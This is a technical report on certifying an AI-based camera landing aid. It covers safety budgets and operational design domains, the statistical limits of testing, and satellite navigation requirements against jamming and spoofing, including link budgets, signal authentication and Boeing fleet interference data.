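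IMO plans to make the Code mandatory after a trial period in which states report their experience. The working group did not have time to draft a framework for this period and can next do so at the committee's session in December 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives a timetable in which the mandatory code is adopted by 1 July 2030 and takes effect on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption. A ship ordered now might spend years in service before a mandatory code applies to it, so its owner has good reason to agree on evidence with the flag state and the classification society, the private body that surveys ships and certifies their construction.

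### Status in December 2026

| Sector | Binding | Draft or non-binding | Satellite interference | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 or US airworthiness rules, with the certification basis of each aircraft; Article 108, which binds the Commission | NPA 2025-07 (consultation closed); Concept Papers; ED-324/ARP6983 (draft); FAA roadmap | A subject for receiver standards; not named in Article 15 of the AI Act | Named in Article 15(5), which the Commission must take into account in new rules |
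| Road | UN Regulations 155, 157 and 171 where countries apply them; Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | UN Regulation 185 (objections possible until about 30 January 2027); UNECE AI document; ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (published, voluntary) | Spoofed GNSS messages named in UN Regulation 155 | Listed as a risk in the draft UNECE AI document; France argued in June for keeping the entry |
| Shipping | SOLAS; collision regulations | MASS Code (in effect, non-mandatory) | Not named in the SOLAS rule on position receivers | Not named in SOLAS or the collision regulations |
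| Products directly under the EU AI Act | Article 15, but only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | prEN 18282 (draft) | Not named | Named in Article 15(5) and in prEN 18282 |

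## Turning a safety target into robustness numbers

Because the texts on AI set no failure rates, a developer has to start from aviation's older safety rules. These limit how often a function may fail, with stricter limits for more harmful failures. The developer then derives numbers for each part from those limits. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 takes this approach. Its principle is that an AI technology should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system.

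### The function and its failure conditions

The first step is to state what the system does and when. For the landing camera, the statement might be "In daylight, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway threshold, the system shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the approach path to the selected runway."

These limits come from a project in which the Swiss company Daedalean studied a camera landing aid with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and lists five kinds of failure: tracking something that is not a runway, missing a runway in plain view, losing a runway briefly, picking one up too late, and tracking the right runway but reporting the wrong position. An error also counts as a failure if the system's reported uncertainty is too small to explain it.

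The main distinction in the safety assessment is between loss of guidance and misleading guidance. If the system misses the runway or detects it late, the pilot has no guidance. If it gives a wrong position or tracks a taxiway as a runway, the pilot gets false guidance that looks usable. Jamming mainly causes loss of guidance, while spoofing and perception errors mainly cause misleading guidance.

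A loss can also turn into misleading guidance. When Daedalean's system loses track of the runway, it extrapolates the position for a short time and then stops giving guidance. If that time were too long, the pilot would be following an outdated estimate. For this reason, a hazard list should separate announced from unannounced losses. Balduzzi and colleagues drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, for unannounced loss and for unannounced erroneous guidance.

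Each failure condition needs its own measure, because a single accuracy score for the network would cover none of them. Balduzzi and colleagues measure false runways by their number per flight hour, and missed runways by the probability that a visible runway stays undetected for more than a set number of seconds. They measure misleading guidance by the probability that the output remains valid when the error exceeds a set value.

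### Severity and permitted probability

Aviation authorities grade each failure condition by its worst credible effect. The table lists the usual limits for large aeroplanes and the looser limits in FAA guidance (AC 23.1309-1E) for the smallest class, single-engine piston aeroplanes.

| Severity | Typical effect | Large aeroplane, per flight hour | Small piston aeroplane, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
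| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

Losing camera guidance in daylight is probably a minor failure if the pilot is alerted, because the pilot can look out of the window or go around. Misleading guidance is worse. In its analysis of Daedalean's system, EASA assumes that the system can contribute to failures with a severity of up to hazardous when it only feeds a display, and expects more severe ones if it is linked to an autopilot. The severity grade therefore depends on the pilot and the weather as well as the camera.

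The example uses the large-aeroplane limit for a hazardous failure, 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If an average flight lasts an hour and ends in one approach, this allows misleading guidance on 1 in 10 million approaches. A small piston aeroplane might be allowed 1 in 100,000. The stricter figure is a useful illustration because it is close to ICAO's integrity risk limit for satellite signals used in approaches down to about 200 feet, which is 2 in 10 million per approach.

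An announced loss of guidance is a minor failure, so the limit is 1 in 1,000 approaches. GPS signal losses have become so common in some regions that a system that withdrew its guidance at every loss would probably exceed even this generous limit there. The camera and inertial unit must therefore be able to continue without satellites for at least the last few minutes of the approach.

Other sectors start from different quantities. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. At the highest grade, it recommends a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures, but this does not cover a computer that misreads a road without any hardware fault. IMO's guidelines for safety assessment use the yearly risk of death, with a tolerable maximum of 1 in 1,000 for crew and 1 in 10,000 for passengers. A ship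 designer therefore needs an accident model that relates position errors to the risk of death before setting any limit for the navigation system.

### The operational design domain of the landing camera

A failure rate means little unless the developer also states the conditions under which it applies. Most of the limits in the ODD below come from Balduzzi and colleagues, but the runway widths, brightness limits and rain rule were added for this example.

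| Parameter | Range in the ODD | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | Meet the error limits at the far end; stop guidance outside the range |
| Glide angle | 2.5° to 8° | Train and test across the whole band, including the rare steep approaches |
| Sideways position | Within 5° of the extended centreline | Find the runway when it is off centre |
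| Aircraft attitude | Heading within 30° of the runway, pitch up to 20°, roll up to 30° | Find the runway when it is tilted in the image |
| Light | Sun more than 5° above the horizon; image brightness within set limits | Check both before and during guidance |
| Visibility | At least 4 km; light rain allowed, fog excluded | Pilot confirms visibility; test with drops on the lens |
| Runway type | Hard surface, 18 to 45 metres wide, visible markings, listed in the onboard database | Refuse unlisted runways; verify the stored widths |
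| Parallel runways | Up to three, with the pilot choosing | Never guide to a taxiway or to a runway the pilot did not choose |

The rows depend on each other. Two nautical miles is 3.7 km, so with 4 km of visibility the runway should be visible from everywhere the system operates. The narrowest runway at the greatest distance determines how precisely the network must place the corners. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an 18-metre runway spans fewer than 10 pixels at 2 nautical miles. If the system estimated distance from width alone, a one-pixel error in the width would change the estimate by about 380 metres, or 20 metres of height on a 3° approach path. Keeping the height error below 10 metres at that distance would require a width error below half a pixel.

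EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system operates, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the part that contains the trained model. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that the car industry uses "ODD" for the whole system, so a supplier that works in both sectors may misread a specification. They add that the ODD must be more detailed than the operational domain, because developers use it to select and check their data.

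Brightness shows why the extra detail matters. In the FAA project's flight tests, the camera had a fixed aperture and a 5-millisecond exposure limit, and its images were darker than the scene looked to people on board. The sun can therefore be high enough for the pilot to see while the images are too dark for the network. EASA accordingly lists time of day and weather under the operational domain, and brightness and contrast under the ODD.

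Balduzzi and colleagues sort the resulting requirements into software, hardware and data requirements. The range of glide angles is a data requirement, which developers meet by collecting enough images at every angle. Stopping the guidance outside the distance limits is a software requirement. Data requirements cannot form a separate item because nobody can verify them without the hardware or software that runs the network.

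A developer must also know how often real flights leave the ODD. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) assumes glide angles spread around 3° when estimating a runway detector's failure probability. If the stated spread of 0.5° is a standard deviation, about one approach in six would be shallower than 2.5° and would get no guidance from the example system. That rate would be more than a hundred times the budget for loss, so the developer would have to widen the ODD or restrict when pilots may select the system.

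Developers who rely on a simulator can end up drawing the ODD too narrowly. The ODD in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) covers only a single unobstructed runway in clear daylight, partly because of limits in the image-generation tool. This is reasonable for research, but the order of work in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) suits a product better. Landing experts first use aviation standards to define a cone of permitted approaches, and the system must support a landing from anywhere inside it. Developers then build the data set to match the cone.

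### What testing can show

Suppose the system gives misleading guidance with probability p on each approach, and approaches are independent. The probability of flying n approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 3,000 approaches without a failure supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. One failure in the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the developer would then need about 4,700 approaches in total, with no second failure, to support 1 in 1,000.

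Demonstrating the full budget of 1 in 10 million takes 30 million clean approaches. At six minutes per circuit, this is 3 million flight hours, or about 340 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making 300 approaches a year, would take a century. Retraining the network changes the system under test, so at least part of the count would have to start again. The FAA project flew eighteen approaches. Even if all had been flawless, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate is below about 15%, and there were some minor failures.

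Counting images instead of approaches does not help. At 70 knots and 20 images a second, two approaches produce about 3,500 images, but they show at most two runways and two kinds of weather. An unusual marking that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* therefore splits its data by runway, so that no runway appears in both training and testing.

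Simulation makes it practical to run 30 million approaches, including ones that would be dangerous in reality. But the resulting bound applies to the simulator. To apply it to real flights, the developer would have to show that the simulator omits no condition that causes failures as often as once in 10 million approaches, which is as hard to test as the original claim. The bound also depends on how failure is defined. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* counts missed runways as failures, so a low estimate is some evidence that loss of guidance is rare, but it does not bound the probability of misleading guidance.

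An average rate can also hide a concentrated risk. If one approach in 1,000 is to an airfield whose markings always cause a network error, the fleet average is 1 in 1,000, but an aircraft based there faces that error every time it lands there. EASA notes that the error measures used for these estimates are averages and that safety assessments must take this into account. It also wants developers to find the parts of the ODD where errors are high and deal with them, for example by changing the architecture or restricting use.

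### Dividing the budget

Testing can support only about 1 in 1,000 for the learned component, so other parts of the system have to supply the remaining factor of 10,000. A designer first divides the budget among the causes of misleading guidance. The shares below are illustrative.

| Cause of misleading guidance | Share per approach |
|---|---|
| Network is wrong, monitor misses it and pilot does not notice | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
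| Filter accepts a faulty satellite or inertial measurement | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Camera, computer or display fails without warning | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Runway database is wrong | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The database needs a share because the camera depends on it for scale. If the database lists a 30-metre runway as 45 metres wide, every distance calculated from the width is 50% too long, even if the network places all four corners perfectly.

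The network's share is the product of three probabilities. Suppose the network is dangerously wrong on 1 approach in 1,000, the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors, and the pilot fails to notice 1 in 20 of what remains:

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

Demonstrating this product directly would take 60 million approaches without a failure. Demonstrating each factor separately takes 3,000 approaches for the network, 3,000 wrong outputs fed to the monitor, and about 60 simulator sessions in which the pilot has to catch a false display. Each bound has 95% confidence, but confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%, so a careful designer leaves some margin.

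The saving depends on assumptions that the tests do not check. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of the network's errors, which is doubtful when both work from the same image. The 3,000 wrong outputs must also resemble the errors the network makes in service, which are scarce. The pilot's miss rate of 1 in 20 depends on a clear view of the runway, and it may rise as pilots come to trust a display that has always been right. Without a pilot, the monitor would have to miss no more than 1 error in 20,000, which would take 60,000 trials to show.

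*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a vision-based landing system in which the network only detects the runway, and conventional software tracks the corners from image to image. The system checks the network's output against the network's confidence score, the geometry of a runway, a health monitor, and the positions from radio landing guidance and from GPS with inertial navigation. For the example aircraft, the most valuable check is probably comparing the camera's position estimate with the satellite position, since glare does not affect a satellite receiver. This check is unavailable when satellite signals are jammed, so designers have to decide whether the camera may continue alone and what error rate they can then claim.

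EASA gives a similar sequence for the learned component itself. The developer defines its failure modes, chooses performance measures and works out what they imply for the probability of each failure. The developer then adds a margin for unseen data, using generalisation bounds, and analyses how later processing, such as the filter, changes those probabilities. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probabilities from machine learning with safety analysis is challenging and needs further work.

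### How assurance levels follow from severity

Aviation authorities require more rigorous software development when a failure would be more severe. They do not give ordinary software bugs a failure rate, because a bug is present in every aircraft with that software and produces the same wrong result whenever the same inputs and conditions occur. On large aeroplanes, a function gets assurance level A if its failure would be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. Under DO-178C, developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D.

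A learned component needs evidence for both its assurance level and its error rate. The assurance level determines how carefully the developer must manage the data, training and verification, and the measured error rate goes into the budget. Meeting every objective at level C does not show that the network errs on only 1 approach in 1,000.

The level also determines whether EASA will consider the design. Issue 2 states that EASA will at first accept only learned components that contain no level A or B items, because experience is limited and methods for some objectives are missing. Misleading guidance is hazardous, which normally means level B. The FAA's guidance requires only level C for a hazardous failure on a small piston aeroplane, so an advisory camera there is a more realistic first project than the same camera on an airliner.

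Architecture may offer another way around the limit. The development standard ARP4754 lets a designer split a level B function between independent parts, for example with a monitor at level B and the part it checks at level C. EASA rules out such reductions for items "within AI/ML constituents", which seems to permit a split between the network and a conventional monitor outside it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, read the limit more strictly, saying that a learned component cannot get a lower level simply because it is part of a larger system. A developer whose design depends on the split should settle this with EASA before building.

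The FAA has no equivalent published limit, but it has started modestly. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruise altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose this level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without much risk to flights. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It assumes level A for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centreline after touchdown, and proposes three cameras, on the nose and both wings. Extra cameras protect well against a broken lens, but low sun may affect all three at once, and EASA expects developers to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors.

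### Why a deliberate attack has no comparable failure rate

The 3/n rule treats past approaches as a fair sample of future ones. This assumption is workable for raindrops and worn markings, which do not respond to the aircraft's defences, but an attacker can wait until the tests are over, choose the airfield and the moment, and change methods after a failed attempt. Three thousand approaches without a failure therefore provide almost no evidence about the first attack. Once an attacker finds a pattern that shifts where the system detects the runway, it may work every time.

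EASA requires a separate information security risk assessment. The developer identifies attacks that could affect safety, reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and verifies the protection by analysis, review and security tests. Analysts can rate how feasible an attack is instead of using a failure rate. EASA also warns that protection for a learned component may weaken faster than protection for ordinary aviation technology, and wants such systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

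Spoofing is partly an exception, because many aircraft fly through false signals meant for someone else. Authorities can count these encounters to help designers estimate exposure, but the counts are a poor basis for a budget because they can rise sharply when a conflict starts. If spoofing affected 1 approach in 1,000 and always misled the system, the total would be 10,000 times over budget. It is safer to assume that spoofing is present and require the system either to keep its guidance within limits or to withdraw it in time.

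## Setting interference requirements for satellite navigation

An aircraft's satellite receiver must pass interference tests before an authority approves it. The existing standards cover accidental interference reasonably well, but they are not enough to set the radio requirements for the landing aircraft. The highest power levels they cover for deliberate jamming are far below what a small transmitter produces nearby, and they hardly address spoofing.

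### The interference mask

ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume 1* (2006), the standard for radio navigation aids, sets the international interference limits and has been amended several times since. The limits apply at the antenna port, where the signal leaves the antenna. States write the standard into national rules, as the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Compliance to Annex-10* (2023) does. RTCA and EUROCAE turn the limits into tests for receiver manufacturers.

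The mask gives power in dBW (decibels relative to one watt), and values in dBW are 30 lower than in dBm. The curve is lowest around L1, the main civil GPS frequency at 1,575.42 MHz. Within about 10 MHz of L1, the receiver must tolerate narrowband interference of only −150.5 dBW, slightly less than 10⁻¹⁵ watts. At 1,610 MHz, where filters can remove most of the interference, it must tolerate −60 dBW, about a billion times as much.

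Even −150.5 dBW is about six times the specified minimum power of a GPS signal, −158.5 dBW. The receiver can still use the signal because it multiplies everything it receives by a copy of the satellite's code, which concentrates the satellite's power and spreads out most interference. A pure tone can be an exception because the civil GPS code repeats every millisecond. This puts the code's power into spectral lines 1 kHz apart, and a tone that falls on one of these lines is only partly spread out. The mask is therefore strictest for narrowband interference and looser for wideband noise.

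The interference limits are 6 dB lower, about a quarter of the power, for a receiver that is still searching for satellites. A receiver may therefore keep tracking satellites through interference that would stop it from finding them in the first place. A crew that resets a working receiver inside a jammed area could lose satellite navigation until the aircraft leaves the area.

For other radio services, spectrum regulators often use a 1 dB rise in the receiver's noise as the criterion. Interference causes this rise when its power is about a quarter of the noise power. Aviation tests instead check whether the receiver still performs with interference at the mask. This gives a developer more useful evidence, but only up to the levels tested.

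The standards bodies mainly considered accidental interference. The RTCA working group had to assess current and expected interference, update the rejection criteria for receivers, and define a limit on emissions from mobile satellite services in the neighbouring band. Such work relies on regulators to keep strong transmitters out of the GPS band, which the ITU calls essential.

Stanisak and Musmann (2026) write in *GNSS Anti-Jam Systems for Civil Aviation* that the standards include very limited tests for in-band interference and no mandatory tests for unlawful interference. They work for Aerodata, which installs anti-jam equipment, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the power levels in the mask support it.

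### The power of a one-watt jammer

A link budget adds up the gains and losses between a transmitter and a receiver. In free space, the loss in decibels over a distance d at wavelength λ is

$$L = 20\log_{10}\left(\frac{4\pi d}{\lambda}\right)$$

and the received power is

$$P_r = P_t + G_t + G_r - L$$

where P_t is the transmitted power in dBW and the two G terms are the antenna gains in decibels. At L1 the wavelength is 0.19 metres, so the loss over 10 km is 116.4 dB. One watt is 0 dBW. If both antennas have a gain of 0 dB, the receiver meets −116.4 dBW. One watt is a modest power, less than many handheld radios transmit.

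The comparison with the mask depends on how widely the jammer spreads its power around L1.

| Bandwidth of the interference | Mask limit | Excess from 1 watt at 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 700 Hz | −150.5 dBW | 34 dB (about 2,600 times) |
| 10 kHz | −143.5 dBW | 27 dB (about 500 times) |
| 100 kHz to 1 MHz | −140.5 dBW | 24 dB (about 260 times) |
| 20 MHz | −127.5 dBW | 11 dB (about 13 times) |

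The 34 dB gap means the jammer delivers about 2,600 times the narrowband power the receiver must tolerate. The receiver may not fail at that power, because the mask is a minimum and a good design has some margin, but certification provides no evidence about how it behaves there.

Received power falls with the square of distance, so a one-watt narrowband jammer would have to be about 510 km away to meet the narrowband limit. An airliner at 35,000 feet can receive a ground transmitter only as far as the horizon, roughly 425 km away, so in this calculation every such jammer within the horizon exceeds the limit. For a small aircraft 300 metres above flat ground, the horizon is about 70 km away, and a jammer at that distance exceeds the limit by 17 dB.

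The antenna sits on top of the fuselage, which weakens signals from below. If this reduces the interference by 10 dB, the gap at 10 km shrinks from 34 to 24 dB and the 510 km distance falls to 160 km. The benefit varies with the aircraft and its bank angle, so a developer should measure it before relying on it.

States measured interference of −120 to −80 dBm (−150 to −110 dBW) around the Baltic. That ranges from about the narrowband limit to about 40 dB above it, so the one-watt example is not extreme.

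A requirement for the landing aircraft could set two levels of interference power. The receiver would have to keep its position error within limits at any power up to the first level. Between the first and second levels, it could lose its position but would have to report the loss, output no false data and recover afterwards. Setting the first level at −126 dBW would cover a narrowband one-watt jammer 10 km away, after 10 dB of shielding, but the receiver would have to tolerate 24 dB more interference than the standards require. It is probably better to leave the first level at the standards' interference mask and set the second at −126 dBW, since the camera and inertial unit must be able to finish the approach without satellites anyway.

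### Why spoofing needs separate requirements

A spoofer can work with far less power than a jammer. Suppose its signal reaches the antenna port at −155 dBW, which is more than twice the minimum power of a genuine signal but below the mask's narrowband limit. From 10 km away, the spoofer would need to transmit only about 0.14 milliwatts. Because the false signal carries the right code, it benefits from the multiplication as much as a genuine one does, so a receiver that fully complies with the mask can still compute a false position.

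Checking whether the ranges agree does not reliably catch this. If the spoofer calculates every false range for the same false position x′, each measurement satisfies

$$\rho_i = \lVert x' - s_i \rVert + c\,b' + \varepsilon_i$$

with one common clock error b′. The ranges agree as well as genuine ones would. The check is more useful when the receiver tracks a mixture of genuine and false signals, since no single position fits both. Boeing's Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, describes such mixtures as typical of the messy radio environment around a spoofer.

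Most certified aircraft receivers use only the oldest civil GPS signal, on L1. A new generation will use two frequencies and several satellite constellations. Interference on L1 alone would leave the second frequency usable, and a spoofer would have to imitate more signals to produce a consistent false position. An attacker could still jam both frequencies or imitate the additional signals, so the change makes attacks harder but does not prevent them.

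RTCA and EUROCAE published a first standard for these receivers, DO-401/ED-259A, in September 2023, but authorities do not plan to approve equipment under it. Its successor, DO-401A/ED-259B, is meant to be the first they can use for certification. Murphy expected its final review in December 2026 and publication in early 2027.

The new standard includes a more advanced check of the satellites against one another for horizontal navigation. It also requires receivers to recover after they leave an area of interference. This requirement is modest, but it addresses a problem that airlines often have. The joint committee is also working on Galileo's message authentication. Developers who want specific spoofing tests now must still write their own.

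### Reducing interference at the antenna

Receivers in other fields use filters that remove a narrow tone or blank short pulses. According to Stanisak and Musmann, aircraft navigation equipment does not use these filters because the certification standards do not cover them. The filters also work only against particular kinds of interference.

An adaptive antenna, or controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA), is more general. It has several elements, and a control unit adjusts the delay of each element's signal before adding the signals together. The right delays make signals from the jammer's direction cancel and can make satellite signals reinforce each other. An antenna with n elements can suppress up to n − 1 separate interferers, so a four-element unit can suppress three. To bring the narrowband jammer in the example within the mask, the antenna would need to suppress the interference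 by 34 dB, or by 24 dB if the fuselage already provides 10 dB.

Aerodata has obtained an EASA supplemental type certificate, an approval for a modified aircraft, that lets pilots switch their navigation receiver to such an antenna during jamming. The company describes this as the first approval of its kind for a civil aircraft. Because no equipment standard existed, the safety assessment compared the risk of using the uncertified antenna with the risk of losing many GPS-dependent functions. It concluded that the antenna made the aircraft safer overall when used within the limits in the flight manual. This argument is weaker for an aircraft that has a good alternative to satellite navigation.

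Adaptive antennas can also introduce errors. Changing the delays moves the antenna's phase centre, the point to which the range measurements refer. The shift may not matter for ordinary navigation, but it can spoil the most precise satellite positioning. According to Murphy, protecting integrity while the antenna adapts is a major issue for RTCA and EUROCAE, which have only just begun working together on a standard. They are starting with an L1-only antenna that airlines can retrofit.

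### What signal authentication can and cannot stop

Authentication helps a receiver check that a signal came from the satellite. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) has been operational since 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. It protects the navigation message, which contains the satellite's orbit and clock data.

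The satellite sends the message with a short tag computed with a secret key, and it discloses the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver uses the key to recompute the tag, then checks that the two tags match and that the key belongs to a chain Galileo has signed. A forger cannot produce a valid tag before Galileo discloses the key, but anyone can afterwards, so the receiver needs the approximate time from another source to reject late messages. In live trials, receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine messages from altered ones (ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*).

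A receiver calculates its position from the signal's arrival time as well as its contents, but OSNMA does not authenticate the arrival time. An attacker could still shift the position by copying a genuine message onto a signal with a false delay. Fernandez-Hernandez (2026) writes in *Beyond OSNMA* that OSNMA makes replaying signals harder, provided the receiver also checks the unpredictable parts.

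Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to protect the ranging signal itself. Galileo encrypts the code of a signal called E6-C, and the receiver then works as follows:

1. Before the flight, it downloads short pieces of the code, which Galileo has encrypted a second time with OSNMA keys that are still secret.
2. In flight, it records a few tens of milliseconds of the E6-C signal.
3. It waits until OSNMA discloses the key, then decrypts the matching piece of code.
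4. It searches for this piece in the recording. If it finds it, the arrival time gives an authenticated range.

The receiver never has to store Galileo's own secret keys, which suits equipment that anyone can buy and take apart. The service will be free.

On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed positions from it (ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*). EUSPA calls this the first civil position authenticated through both navigation data and ranging (*Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)*, 2026). A position fix needs at least four satellites, so the test with five demonstrated the principle but provides little evidence about availability over a full day. Fernandez-Hernandez had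 expected an initial service in early 2027. ESA later said only that validation and accreditation will take place in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

Neither service protects against jamming, because a receiver cannot authenticate a signal it cannot receive. Meaconing, the rebroadcasting of genuine signals, also remains a threat because the rebroadcast signal contains the genuine code. A rebroadcaster 10 km away adds at least 33 microseconds to every range. A receiver that has been tracking genuine signals can detect the resulting jump in its clock error, but one that has just restarted needs a good independent clock to do so.

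The delay is a problem for landing. In one example from Fernandez-Hernandez, the receiver authenticates its position every 30 seconds. At 70 knots, the landing aircraft flies more than a kilometre in that time. Its camera guidance runs from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold. The aircraft covers those 1.7 nautical miles in about 87 seconds, so it would get about three authenticated positions. Authenticated positions could confirm that the satellite position was sound before guidance began, but the filter would need another check between authentications.

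SAS also does not fit the aircraft receivers now in preparation, because it relies on the E6-C signal and those receivers use only the L1 and L5 frequencies. OSNMA is closer to use in aviation because its data arrive on Galileo's signal at the L1 frequency, but it authenticates only Galileo. An unauthenticated GPS signal can still distort a position that combines both systems, unless the receiver uses Galileo to check GPS. Requiring "an authenticated receiver" would therefore be too vague. The requirement should state which measurements the receiver authenticates, how old the last check may be, and what happens to the position when a check fails.

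### What spoofing leaves behind

Receivers and the systems connected to them store data, so false signals can still cause problems after the aircraft has flown out of their range. The inertial system may keep wrong corrections, the receiver may search for the wrong satellites because its date is false, or computers may keep a false time or altitude.

*GPS Spoofing* (OPSGROUP, 2024) dates the first series of spoofing events to September 2023, around Baghdad. OPSGROUP, a membership group for flight crews and operators, received about 20 reports of similar failures in navigation computers and apparent failures of inertial systems. Some crews could not navigate independently afterwards and needed headings from air traffic control.

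That December, the cargo airline UPS warned its pilots that false ground-proximity alerts could occur during spoofing or at any time afterward, according to AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024). False GPS altitudes had contaminated the warning system. Stopping the flight management computer from using GPS did not protect the warning system, which receives GPS data by a separate path. A developer therefore has to trace every system that uses satellite position, altitude or time, not just isolate one computer from the receiver.

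Some inertial systems are especially vulnerable. Stanisak and Musmann distinguish full inertial reference systems from cheaper hybrid ones that need regular satellite updates. Hybrid systems can bridge a short outage but cannot supply a continuous position on their own. Spoofing can degrade their combined position very quickly, and under certain conditions they can neither detect nor correct the error. A small aircraft is more likely to have a hybrid system, so the landing aircraft could lose two of its three position sources to one transmitter.

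Boeing has the best fleet data. It installed monitoring software on 841 of its 777s and 45 of its 787s, which together flew 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025. Murphy reports interference symptoms on 90,532 of them, about 30%. On 92% of the affected flights, the symptoms cleared before landing.

| Symptom | Share of affected flights | Recovered before landing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of GPS | 72% | 94% |
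| Wrong position or altitude | 19% | 88% |
| Wrong date or time | 9% | 77% |

The remaining 8% is about 7,200 flights, or roughly 1 in 42 of all flights in the sample. This is far above the example's limit of 1 in 1,000 for loss of guidance. Some of these flights probably landed where interference was still present, so the figure overstates how often damage persisted after the aircraft left the interference. But it is still a fair measure of how often a crew arrives without a properly working receiver.

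Recovery from date and time errors varied by receiver, from 45% for one 777 model to 93% for the 787's. Murphy warns that the models faced different interference, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. The 777 model also recovered from 98% of GPS losses, so a single recovery requirement is inadequate. A specification should list loss, false position and false time separately, each with its own time limit.

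### Boeing's response

Boeing divides its response into three stages, which *Recommended Best Practices in Case of GNSS Interference* (Mate, 2025) labels "Contain, Improve, Resilient". The first consists mostly of information and procedures. Boeing has set up a task force, holds monthly calls with airlines, and has written bulletins for crews of all major models.

The second stage changes existing equipment. It includes new receiver software, a more resilient ground-proximity warning system and better selection between sensors. According to Mate, the aim is to turn spoofing into denial of service, so that the aircraft loses satellite navigation instead of following a false position. This is sensible because, in the landing aircraft's budget, the limit for an announced loss of guidance is 10,000 times looser than the limit for misleading guidance.

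In the third stage, Boeing wants crews to be able to operate normally despite interference. The plans include dual-frequency receivers, adaptive antennas, new sources of position and time, and a review of every system that uses GPS. In August 2026, Boeing still listed its receiver, warning-system and inertial updates as in progress. Murphy thinks there is a limit to how robust satellite navigation can become and expects aircraft to keep needing alternatives, with inertial navigation covering short outages.

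In his diagram of a current aircraft, systems such as the autopilot and flight management computer compare satellite data with other sensors. Engineers designed these comparisons for signal failures, and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. Many functions use the satellite date and time without any comparison. A developer of the landing aircraft should not give these comparisons a numerical share in the safety budget until tests with false signals have measured how well they work.

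### Resilience levels for a purchase contract

The US Department of Homeland Security published its Resilient Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Conformance Framework in December 2020 for critical infrastructure such as power grids and telecommunications. The page for CISA's *Resilient PNT Conformance Framework (Version 2.0)* describes it as guidance for defining how resilient equipment should behave. The framework has four levels, each including the requirements of the levels below it. Equipment that does not reach Level 1 counts as non-resilient.

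The right-hand column shows what a buyer of the landing aircraft's navigation system might add. The numbers are illustrative.

| Level | What the equipment must do | What a buyer could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return to normal after the threat ends, by manual reset if necessary; allow users to clear its memory | The pilot can complete the reset in flight within two minutes |
| 2 | Keep giving a solution during the threat, with no limit on how far it degrades; exclude compromised sources; recover automatically | Full recovery within 60 seconds of leaving the interference, including date and time |
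| 3 | Keep the degradation within bounds; compare sources and prevent one from corrupting another | The error stays below the alert limit, or the system withdraws its guidance in time |
| 4 | Continue without degradation, using different technologies so that one threat cannot defeat them all | Normal performance through the whole approach under named jamming and spoofing scenarios |

Spirent, a maker of satellite test equipment, points out that a Level 1 system may stop working during an incident, which makes it resilient but not robust. Level 2 is dangerous in an aircraft because it allows unbounded errors, which can be worse than no position at all. The hybrid inertial systems that spoofing corrupts would fail Level 3 because false satellite data corrupt a second source.

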